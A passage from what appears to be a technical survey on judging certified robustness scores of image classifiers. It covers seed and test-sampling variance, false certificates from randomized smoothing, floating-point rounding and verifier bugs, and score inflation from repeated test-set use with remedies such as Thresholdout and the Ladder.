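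To account for seed variation, Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw when they trained each method with three seeds. This threshold screens out many small gaps, but it is looser than a 5% test. If two methods each had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between single runs would have a 95% margin of 1.4 points. Mao and colleagues found larger standard deviations on CIFAR-10, up to 0.68.

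The threshold doesn't account for the sampling of test images either. A gap of 0.5 points is 50 images, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the networks disagreed on at most 650. At the average of 1,509 disagreements, the gap would have to be about 0.76 points. More seeds would not reduce this sampling error, because every seed is evaluated on the same 10,000 images. A claim that one method beats another on fresh images has to allow for variation from both the seeds and the sampling of test images.

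### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, called clean accuracy in this literature, and each method has settings that trade one for the other. SABR, for example, reached 64.44% certified and 80.15% clean accuracy in one configuration that Kaulen and colleagues found, and 64.11% certified and 81.96% clean in another. There is no agreement on which of these should represent SABR in a table. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, and most other papers do not disclose their aim. A comparison of one configuration per method therefore partly reflects which configuration each author picked.

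They propose comparing each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations for which no other configuration is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. To find it, they ran three automated searches of 100 configurations each for every method and benchmark. They tuned all the important settings together and scored candidates with incomplete verifiers that need little compute. They then ran a branch-and-bound verifier only on the configurations on the resulting front, or on one from each cluster of near-identical ones.

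The table below, calculated from their comparison with the literature, shows how this affects earlier claims of progress. It lists the gap in certified accuracy between a newer method and an older or rival one. The gaps for Kaulen and colleagues use the higher of the two certified scores they list for each method. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, trains on a mixture of interval and linear bounds. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

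| Gap in certified accuracy, in points | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP over CROWN-IBP | 9.27 | 7.30 | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP over SABR | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: MTL-IBP over interval bounds alone | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: MTL-IBP over SABR | 5.63 | 6.77 | 1.81 |

More than half of the original lead over CROWN-IBP disappears, mainly because CROWN-IBP had been badly tuned. Its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% in Mao and colleagues' benchmark to 60.94%, and its clean accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%. At radius 8/255, plain interval-bound training certifies as many images as MTL-IBP, though its clean accuracy is about three points lower. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, but they found that the newer methods perform better at small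 radii than previously reported, especially in clean accuracy.

In the Tiny ImageNet row, the gap of 6.77 points is far outside the unpaired margin of 1.2 points for 10,000 test images, and far larger than any seed variation that Mao and colleagues observed. Yet most of the gap disappeared when Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR properly. A significance test such as McNemar's can show that one network is better than another, but not whether the worse network's training method was properly tuned.

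The new figures also have weaknesses. Kaulen and colleagues tuned these configurations on the test images, which inflates every method's scores. They also ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without a shortcut that reduces training computation, so some of its gain may come from omitting the shortcut. The fast verifiers used in the search predicted final certified accuracy poorly for MTL-IBP at radius 2/255. Across the ten configurations on its front, the rank correlation between the fast verifiers' certified accuracy and the final value was only 0.33, against 0.67 for SABR. The search may well have missed better MTL-IBP networks, so the near-tie with SABR is less certain than it looks.

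Luck also affects which configurations reach a front, because the search trained each one only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were on average worse than others on both accuracies. A fairer test would fix a requirement in advance, such as at least 80% clean accuracy, and use separate validation images to choose each method's best configuration for it. The evaluator would then train both configurations with several seeds and compare their certificates, image by image, on a test set not used to choose them. The better method could depend on the requirement. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR did best where clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP did best where certified accuracy mattered most.

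## Allowing for certificates that may be wrong

A confidence interval around a certified accuracy score assumes every certificate is true, but some may be false. In randomized smoothing, an unlucky draw of noise produces a false certificate with probability at most α, and any verifier can produce one through a rounding error or a bug. The evaluator chooses α, so the correction for unlucky draws is easy to make, and it is tiny. The rate of false certificates from rounding errors and bugs is unknown, and certifying more images does not reduce it.

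### False certificates in one test set

Cohen and colleagues call their published scores "approximate" certified accuracies because the scores count certified images, and a few of the certificates could be false. In an appendix, they turn such a score into a lower bound on the share of the same test images that are truly robust. Suppose K of n images receive the right label and a certificate at radius r.

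1. Call an image good if the smoothed classifier gives the right label everywhere within radius r, and bad otherwise. The number of good images, G, is unknown.
2. The K certificates consist of at most G on good images, plus some number F of false ones on bad images. Each of the n − G bad images receives a false certificate with probability at most α.
3. If the noise is independent from image to image, Bernstein's inequality limits how far F can exceed its mean. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, F ≤ α(n − G) + √(2(n − G)α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.
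4. Since G ≥ K − F, substituting this limit for F gives an inequality for G. Replacing n − G under the square root with the larger number n, and solving for G, gives

G/n ≥ [K/n − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/n) − ln(1/ρ)/(3n)] / (1 − α).

For 245 certified images out of 500, with α and ρ both 0.001, the bound is 48.0%, one point below the score of 49%. Cohen and colleagues call the difference negligible and leave the correction out of their main results. Even if all 500 images were bad, the expected number of false certificates would be at most 0.5. An exact binomial calculation in place of step 3 gives at least 242 good images, or 48.4%, so less than half of the one-point difference comes from the looseness of Bernstein's inequality. With 10,000 images and a score near 60%, the formula subtracts only about 0.2 points.

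The real number of false certificates is probably even lower, because the error rate gets close to α only for images whose true vote share is just below the share the radius requires. A false certificate is practically impossible for an image far below that share.

### The correction for fresh images

The appendix bound applies to one fixed set of images. For a claim about fresh images, let q be the probability that a fresh image receives the right label and a certificate, whether or not the certificate is true. An interval around K/n estimates q. Let c be the population certified accuracy counting only true certificates, which is the probability that a fresh image receives the right label and a true certificate.

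Every image counted in c is robust, so at most a share 1 − c of the population is not robust. Each of those images receives a false certificate with probability at most α. Therefore q ≤ c + α(1 − c), which rearranges to

c ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α).

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 245 out of 500 has a lower limit of 44.5%, which is 4.5 points below the observed 49% because of sampling error. With α = 0.001, the inequality lowers this limit by only another 0.06 points. This correction is smaller than the one point in the appendix because the interval for q already allows for chance in both the noise and the choice of images. We only need to subtract the average rate of false certificates, and applying the appendix bound as well would count the noise twice.

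In terms of risk, the inequality means that 1 − c is at most (1 − q)/(1 − α). An α of 0.001 raises any upper limit on the certified risk by about a thousandth of its value, so the correction matters little even for a claim of very low risk. An α of 0.05 would lower the 44.5% by 2.9 percentage points. There is little reason to use so large an α, since Cohen and colleagues found that their scores hardly changed with α.

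### Robust images lost to a small noise sample

Sampling noise causes a much larger error in the conservative direction. The procedure uses a lower bound on the winning label's probability, so it fails to certify images that are only just robust enough, and drawing fewer noisy copies leaves more of them uncertified.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, calculated how much using a lower bound on the winning probability can reduce the score. To be certified at radius r, an image needs a winning probability p of at least Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With N noisy copies, the lower bound falls short of p by about z√(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most z/(2√N), where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. An image is lost if its p exceeds the requirement by less than this shortfall. If p is uniformly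 distributed between 0.5 and 1 across images, at most z/√N of them are lost.

The table gives this limit for α = 0.001 and the largest radius the procedure can certify when all N copies receive the same label.

| Noisy copies per image | Largest certifiable radius | Limit on lost certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 30.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 9.8 points |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.1 points |
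| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.0 point |

The uniform distribution is a convenient assumption, but in the histograms that Seferis and colleagues plot, p is concentrated near 1. They tested the limit on Cohen and colleagues' classifiers at σ = 0.5, and the measured loss, averaged over radii, stayed below it. At a single radius, the loss can far exceed the limit. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 scored 49% at radius 0.5. With 100 copies it could not certify any radius above 0.375, so its score at 0.5 would be zero, a loss of 49 points compared with the formula's limit of 31.

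Seferis and colleagues also measured the average certified radius. Cutting the copies from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced it by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10, depending on the noise level, and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. That loss may be acceptable for a rough robustness profile, given that the computation falls tenfold. The interval around the score remains valid, because it estimates what the procedure certifies with 1,000 copies, but the score understates true robust accuracy by more than it would with 10,000.

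Later work avoids much of this trade-off by letting the number of copies vary. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. An evaluator can then stop drawing noise as soon as an image clearly passes or fails at the chosen radius. With an ordinary interval, stopping when the count looks good would push the error rate above α. Voráček also gives a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson limit that yields strictly stronger certificates. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to networks that output a score for each class instead of a single vote.

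### Rounding errors

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. If rounding makes a certificate false, neither α nor the δ of a confidence interval accounts for the error.

Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that the standard smoothing procedure can certify radii that are all false. They designed a classifier for which the procedure certified an ℓ2 radius of 1.26 around a point, although another point about 0.8 away received a different label. They also proved that a classifier exists with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A score of 1,000 out of 1,000 gives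 a 95% lower confidence limit of 99.7%, but the true robust accuracy on those images at that radius is zero.

Their remedy rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of values before the network sees it, and draws the rounded noise directly with a method whose errors they can bound. They compared the new procedure with the standard one on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using normally trained networks at four noise levels and nine radii. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, no score differed by more than 0.4 points, or two images. For a second set of networks, with 10,000 copies per image, the new procedure scored 1.0 point higher at one radius, and no other score differed by more than 0.4 points. The comparison suggests that rounding hardly affects the scores of normally trained networks, although Voráček and Hein point out that finding no counterexample does not prove the old certificates correct.

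The new procedure takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 if the evaluator draws one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Drawing fresh noise for each image raises this to 31.70 seconds. Reuse leaves each certificate valid at level α, but one unlucky set of noise can produce false certificates on many images, and Cohen and colleagues' appendix bound no longer applies. The average rate of false certificates is still at most α, so by Markov's inequality the rate for a particular set of noise exceeds 20α with probability at most 5%. The safe correction for α = 0.001 therefore grows from under 0.1 point to about 2 points. Lowering α to 0.00001 reduces the correction to 0.02 points but makes the radii slightly smaller.

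Rounding can also invalidate certificates from verifiers that don't use random noise. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change as the input changes. The certifier does its own calculations exactly, and other researchers have formally verified its code, but it assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray attacked every test image that it certified at the standard radius, on networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. He refuted no certificates on the three normally trained networks.

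He then repeated the test under the assumption that an adversary controls the weights. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy, but the attack refuted 0.25% of the certificates for digits, 2.5% for clothing and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. These are lower bounds, because the attack can miss counterexamples. The refuted CIFAR-10 certificates covered 370 images, or 3.7% of the test set, while the usual 95% interval for 10,000 images extends only about one percentage point either way.

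### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier based on a correct theory can still have faulty code. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe an example from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The team behind the verifier Marabou reported verifying 100% of the instances in a benchmark of vision transformers. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. No tool in the competition had found a counterexample on that benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

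To test verifiers against known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with a total of 206 planted counterexamples that common attacks fail to find. A verifier that certifies any of these 206 instances must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, three well-established verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a version of the benchmark has since become part of the competition. Because the instances were built to be difficult, the number of bugs is a poor guide to how many certificates in published tables are false, but the bugs do show that a verifier's reputation is weak evidence of soundness.

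### When the deployed network computes something else

A certificate for a network as mathematically defined may not hold for the network in use, even if the verifier has no bugs. In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the software library, the processor and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and on some systems it varies from run to run.

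In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network could produce. They designed networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

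Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 images of a handwritten-digit test set. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images, since for each network some possible environment produces wrong labels. All ten configurations failed on the network sensitive to precision. Of the three networks sensitive to the order of additions, all ten configurations passed on the easiest, six failed on the next and all ten failed on the hardest. The result for the hardest network is less worrying in practice, because none of the eight environments they tried triggered the wrong labels.

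These networks, like Murray's altered ones, were built to mislead the verifier. The danger is greatest when the evaluator receives a network from a supplier who benefits from a high score. For a network the evaluator trained, Murray's null result and the near-identical scores in Voráček and Hein's comparison suggest that rounding errors are a minor concern. Bugs in the verifier can affect the results in either case.

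Even without rounding error, a smoothing certificate applies to an ideal classifier that uses the exact vote shares. The deployed system estimates them from a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can therefore use a perturbation within the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain at a high rate. The certificate still protects against a wrong label, apart from each prediction's small error probability, but not against abstention. If abstaining counts as a failure in use, the published score is too high for the deployed system. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead.

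### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest check is to attack every certified input at the certified radius, using the deployed implementation. One success refutes a deterministic certificate if the evaluator confirms in exact arithmetic, as Murray did, that the perturbation stays within the radius. For smoothing, the evaluator must also use a large, fresh noise sample to show that another label wins at the perturbed image. A sound smoothing procedure can still yield a few refutations. With 500 images, independent noise and α = 0.001, four or more false certificates would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so finding four would point to a systematic fault.

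If the attack refutes none of 245 certificates, then by the rule for zero failures we can be 95% confident that it would refute at most 1.2% of the certificates on fresh images. This bounds only the rate of false certificates that the attack can expose. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples and found that an attack can miss all of them, so failing to refute any certificates does not prove the verifier sound.

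An evaluator can also check certificates with a second verifier. If it finds a counterexample to a certificate, and running the network confirms it, the first verifier is wrong. If it times out, the evaluator learns nothing. A cautious evaluator counts only images that both verifiers certify, so a false certificate is counted only if both are wrong about the same image. This helps most when the two share neither code nor an external solver. It doesn't help with faults common to the whole field, as when all ten of Szász and colleagues' configurations failed on the same two networks. Some verifiers also produce a proof that a separate program can check, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the search itself, but Zhou and colleagues note that this option is tied to particular verifiers.

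Of the three checks, only verifying the network in its deployed arithmetic can establish that a certificate holds in use. Voráček and Hein's procedure does this for the noise in smoothing when inputs take a fixed set of values, as image pixels do. Murray's new certifier allows for rounding in the network and in its own calculations. It rejected every certificate that his attacks had refuted and took milliseconds per input. It lowered the score only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. The certifier covers only fairly simple networks, and although Murray checked the theory by machine, the program that applies it is unverified.

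Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier that pushes bounds through the network is sound in use only if the deployment has a fixed order of operations and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. Checking the network's actual code is more direct but does not yet scale to large networks, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). If the verifier has no bugs, a certificate obtained for the deployed arithmetic proves that no perturbation of the input within the radius changes the deployed program's answer. The proof applies only to the configuration that the verifier modelled, so changing the precision, library, processor or batch size can require verifying again.

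## How far repeated use of a test set can inflate a score

A certified accuracy can be too high even if every certificate behind it is true, because researchers may publish the best of many test scores, which is partly due to luck. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, tried 300 configurations for each training method and benchmark. The size of the possible bias depends mainly on whether researchers fix the candidates in advance or use earlier scores to choose later ones.

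### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose T networks have the same population certified accuracy A, and each score differs from A by a normally distributed error Xᵢ with standard deviation s. The best score is A plus the largest error. For any positive λ,

exp(λE[max Xᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ max Xᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λXᵢ)] = T exp(λ²s²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of T positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2 ln T)/s gives

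E[max Xᵢ] ≤ s√(2 ln T).

For a score near 64% on 10,000 images, s is 0.48 points. With 300 networks, the best score therefore exceeds the true accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. If the errors are independent, the average excess is about 1.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends only 0.94 points either way, so an interval around the best score would then almost never contain the true accuracy.

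The bound also holds if the networks differ in true accuracy, because the top-scoring network's error cannot exceed the largest error in the group. The bias is then usually smaller, since a network with higher true accuracy can get the top score with less help from chance. Testing 3,000 networks instead of 300 raises the bound only from 1.6 to 1.9 points.

An evaluator who knows T can widen the interval to allow for the selection. By the union bound, the chance that any of the T intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of the separate chances. Replacing δ with δ/T in Hoeffding's interval therefore gives the half-width

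√(ln(2T/δ)/(2n)).

For 300 networks and 10,000 images, the 95% half-width is 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for a single network. An exact binomial interval at level δ/300 reduces the half-width to 1.8 points for a score near 64%. The 95% confidence applies to all 300 intervals jointly, so the interval for the highest-scoring network is also valid.

### Why similar networks inflate a score less

If the errors in the networks' scores have pairwise correlation ρ, we can split each error into a part that all the networks share and an individual part with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ). As in a paired comparison, the shared part gives no network an advantage, so the average excess is at most s√(1 − ρ)·√(2 ln T). With a correlation of 0.8, the bound for 300 networks falls from 1.6 points to about 0.7. The ordinary 95% interval around the highest score then misses that network's true accuracy roughly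 a quarter of the time.

This bias is also determined by the number of disagreements, the same count that McNemar's test uses. Two networks with equal accuracy A and correlation ρ disagree on a share d = 2A(1 − A)(1 − ρ) of the images, so the bound becomes √(d ln T/n). A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 920 disagreements in 10,000 images. Mao and colleagues' six networks had an average of 1,509 disagreements per pair, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 and a bound of 0.9 points for 300 such networks. Those six were trained with different methods, and configurations of a single method probably agree more often.

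Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that popular test sets have stayed useful for so long partly because models tend to get the same examples right and wrong. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, the average pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Among CIFAR-10 networks from an automated search, agreement was 97.5%, but these networks were about 97% accurate and would have agreed on 94% of images by chance. In both cases, the correlation between two models' mistakes is roughly 0.6.

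Mania and colleagues also prove a tighter union bound that uses the similarity between models. For 50,000 ImageNet images and models with 75.6% accuracy, the standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that the scores of up to 257,397 models are all within one point of their true values. Their bound gives the same guarantee for about four times as many models. For a fixed number of models, it would narrow the interval by only about 4%, because the interval must still cover the error that all the models share. Similarity reduces the selection bias much more than it narrows the interval.

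The effect seems modest in practice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) found that the inflation was usually smaller than the variation between training runs.

### When earlier scores shape later networks

The union bound requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes testing such a list, which is easy to correct for, from adaptive reuse, where researchers choose later models based on earlier scores. Under adaptive reuse, the 300 networks someone trained are only a few of those they might have trained if the scores had been different.

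A developer can use repeated test scores to work out hidden labels. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in two classes. The developer submits arbitrary answers, then changes the answer for one image and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After 300 such changes, the developer knows 300 labels. About half of the original answers for those images were wrong, so correcting them raises the score by about 1.5 points without improving accuracy on new images.

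*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a more efficient attack. The developer submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each image. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. With 300 lists and 10,000 images, the final score is about 53.9%, although the true accuracy is still 50%. The union-bound interval, which extends 2.2 points either side of the score, would wrongly exclude the true value. The intervals for the first 300 lists are valid because those lists were independent of the labels. A single adaptive step is enough to break the guarantee, since only the final list depends on earlier scores.

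Ordinary data analysis can inflate a test score without any intention to cheat. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who selects variables that correlate with the label in both the training data and the test data, then combines them in a classifier. All 10,000 variables were noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With 500 selected variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the 10,000 test points.

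One way to repair the union bound is to count every network the researcher might have trained. A score on n images has n + 1 possible values, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible choices for the next network. Applying the union bound to all of them gives a half-width of about √(k ln(n + 1)/(2n)), which is 37 points for 300 evaluations on 10,000 images. This guarantee holds however the researcher uses the scores, but the interval is too wide to be useful.

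A limited search space gives a much better guarantee. Suppose a training method has six settings with sixteen possible values each, and everything else, including the random seed, is fixed before anyone uses the test set. There are then about 16.8 million possible networks. The union bound over all of them gives a half-width of 3.2 points, no matter how the researcher uses test scores to choose among them. The guarantee fails if the researcher changes the method after seeing scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a related proposal by Arora and Zhang. They estimate overfitting by how much information an expert would need to reconstruct the model, assuming the expert knows the field but nothing that was learned from the test set.

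### Worst-case growth and the number of classes

A query consists of submitting a classifier and seeing its score on a test set of n examples. When each classifier can depend on earlier scores, the largest bias that k queries can produce in a two-class problem grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many queries can double the bias. The bias grows only with √((ln k)/n) if all the classifiers are fixed in advance.

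More classes make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with m classes the bias is at most of order √(k/(mn)) when k is below about n/m, and of order k/n for larger k, both up to logarithmic factors. When k is below this threshold, an attacker therefore needs at least m times as many queries to produce the same bias, up to constants and logarithms. Their efficient attack achieved a bias of order only √(k/(m²n)), which left the correct dependence on m open.

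Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, settled the question with an attack that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest form, the attacker submits label 1 for every image, keeps that answer if the score is at least 1/m, and otherwise submits label 2 for every image. The attack exploits chance differences in how common the labels are, so it would gain nothing on CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common. With more queries, the attacker divides the images into groups and chooses between two labels within each group. The queries are fixed in advance and only the final answer depends on the scores, so adapting the earlier queries does not help the attacker.

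### From robust accuracy to certified accuracy

In these results a query returns ordinary accuracy. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification*, replace it with true robust accuracy. Let h be the highest average robust accuracy on the test set that an attacker can reach with k queries. For k below about n/m, they prove that

Φ·[1/m + Ω(√(k/(mn)))] ≤ h ≤ 1/m + Õ(√(k/(mn))),

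and for larger k that

Φ·[1/m + Ω̃(k/n)] ≤ h ≤ 1/m + Õ(k/n).

Ω means at least a constant multiple of the given expression. Õ and Ω̃ mean at most and at least a constant multiple, respectively, ignoring logarithmic factors. Random guessing has accuracy 1/m.

The factor Φ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input distribution. Xu and Liu's attack builds a classifier that gives every input the label chosen for the nearest test input. This classifier is not robust where two test inputs with different labels are so close that a perturbation can move an input from the region nearest one to the region nearest the other. In their proofs, Φ is the smallest probability, over possible test sets and labels, that such a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within radius r of a fresh input. The formula they print for Φ appears to give the opposite probability. Φ falls as n grows, because more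 test inputs divide the space into smaller regions.

The theorem's upper and lower bounds grow at similar rates, but their values can be far apart. With ten classes, 10,000 images and 300 queries, the explicit upper bound allows a robust accuracy of 65%. The explicit lower bound is only 10.7% even when Φ equals 1, compared with 10% for random guessing. If Φ is below about 0.93, the lower bound falls below 10% and no longer implies that queries help.

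Feldman and colleagues, like Xu and Liu, assume that the analyst has no prior knowledge of the labels, so every labelling is equally likely. Their bounds therefore describe the most that reuse can inflate the score of someone who starts from random guessing. Subtracting such a bound from a trained model's published score of 64% would be meaningless. For an analyst who already has a good model, Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of images that are still hard to classify, and m as the number of plausible labels for each. They also tested attacks that start from an ImageNet model with about 75% accuracy. The best attack restricted each image to the two labels the model rated most likely, and raised accuracy by about three percentage points with 5,000 queries.

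Xu and Liu do not discuss certified accuracy, but their upper bound appears to apply to it, inferring from the form of the indicator Z(r), which equals 1 when the prediction is correct and the verifier certifies it. The proof requires each test input to contribute an independent 0 or 1 for any fixed classifier. With random labels, the probability of a 1 is C/m, where C is the probability that the classifier is robust at a fresh input. For certified accuracy, C becomes the probability that the verifier issues a certificate. The verifier does not use the true label, so the probability of a 1 is still C/m, which is at most 1/m. The rest of the proof counts possible sequences of scores and does not change. The argument does not require a sound verifier, but with randomized smoothing it requires fresh noise for each image.

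The lower bound is harder to extend to certified accuracy. An attack must produce classifiers that the verifier can certify, and a verifier with a time limit might certify few or none of Xu and Liu's nearest-input classifiers. With a complete verifier and unlimited time, certified and robust accuracy are equal and the whole theorem applies. Otherwise, certification may make the attack harder, but nobody seems to have proved by how much.

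### Remedies and what they guarantee

The simplest remedy is a fresh test set that nobody uses until the choice of network is final. The ordinary interval is then valid, however adaptive the search was. Researchers can also split an existing test set. With 5,000 images for the search and 5,000 for one final evaluation, the exact interval for a score near 64% has a half-width of 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 points for 300 fixed candidates evaluated on all 10,000. Splitting also saves verification time, because the slow verifier runs on the second half for only one network. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is not strict, since earlier results on all 10,000 images have influenced which training methods people use.

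A test set is no longer fresh once its score affects another choice. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, therefore recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark challenges and using each as a validation set after its round. The number of images needed grows quickly, since a new set of 10,000 for each of 300 adaptive evaluations would require three million.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues allows many evaluations on one set by limiting what the researcher learns from it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, keeps the test set hidden and compares it with a second data set that the researcher can use freely:

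1. The researcher submits a network, and the algorithm calculates its score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the score on the open set. The researcher learns only that the two scores are close.
3. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

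The noise makes the procedure differentially private, meaning that changing any one test example hardly changes the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues prove that a later choice based only on such outputs is unlikely to overfit the hidden set. For k evaluations, the test set must have on the order of

(ln(k/β)/τ²)·min{B, √(B ln(ln(k/β)/τ))}

examples to keep every answer within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, as long as the budget lasts. The number of evaluations enters only through its logarithm.

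In the simulation with 10,000 noise variables, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%, although Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires. The proven guarantee is hard to reach with ordinary test sets. Even if the constant omitted from the formula were 1, keeping 300 answers within one point at 95% confidence would take about 87,000 images with a budget of 1. For certified accuracy, the open set should probably be a validation set, because networks usually score higher on their training images and that gap would soon use up the budget. The verifier must also process both sets for every network.

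Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether certified accuracy is at least 60%. If the researcher asks 300 questions and at most three answers are unexpected, there are about 4.5 million possible sequences of answers. The final network is then one of at most that many candidates, and the union bound applies to all of them.

The Ladder is designed for leaderboards, where people mainly need to know the best result so far. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a step size η, only if the score beats the previous best by more than η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. The published score can improve by η only about 1/η times, so most submissions reveal very little about the test set. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test examples, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy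 the participants use.

The table compares 95% guarantees for 300 evaluations and 10,000 test images. The first five half-widths and the last come from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, and the Ladder's comes from Blum and Hardt's theorem with the best step size.

| Procedure | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|
| One final evaluation on 10,000 fresh images | 1.4 |
| Search on 5,000 images, one final evaluation on the other 5,000 | 1.9 |
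| 300 networks fixed in advance | 2.2 |
| Adaptive search with yes-or-no answers, at most three unexpected | 3.1 |
| Adaptive search among 16.8 million fixed configurations | 3.2 |
| Adaptive search with the Ladder | 16 |
| Unrestricted adaptive search with exact scores | 37 |

The Ladder's figure applies to the best true accuracy so far, not to the accuracy of each submission. It rises to only about 19 points after a million submissions, but even 16 points is much larger than the gaps between competing training methods.

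Blum and Hardt also give a practical version of the Ladder that chooses its own step size. It accepts a new network's improvement over the previous best if it is larger than one standard error of the paired difference between them. For two certified networks that disagree on 1,509 of 10,000 images, one standard error would be about 0.4 points. Blum and Hardt call the significance test a heuristic, but the method kept the error small when they tested it with the majority-vote attack. On 1,785 submissions to a real competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the best known result are in effect using the Ladder, which would help explain why reuse often does little harm.

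This protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed to guarantee a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Reporting several scores per model can also weaken it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the required test set grows only with ln k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of ln k. Papers on certified training report clean accuracy and often certified accuracy at several radii, so many networks can be the best by some measure. The result may apply less strongly to several radii, because an input certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller radius, so the scores cannot vary freely.

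Thresholdout, SparseValidate and the Ladder require someone to keep the test labels hidden and control access to the scores. The CIFAR-10 labels are public, so anyone can calculate exact scores as often as they like. For a new certified benchmark, an organiser could keep the labels private and run the verifier on submitted networks. A researcher using CIFAR-10 can still fix the search space in advance or hold back part of the test set, and report how many configurations they evaluated on the test images.

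## What has been measured on standard robustness benchmarks

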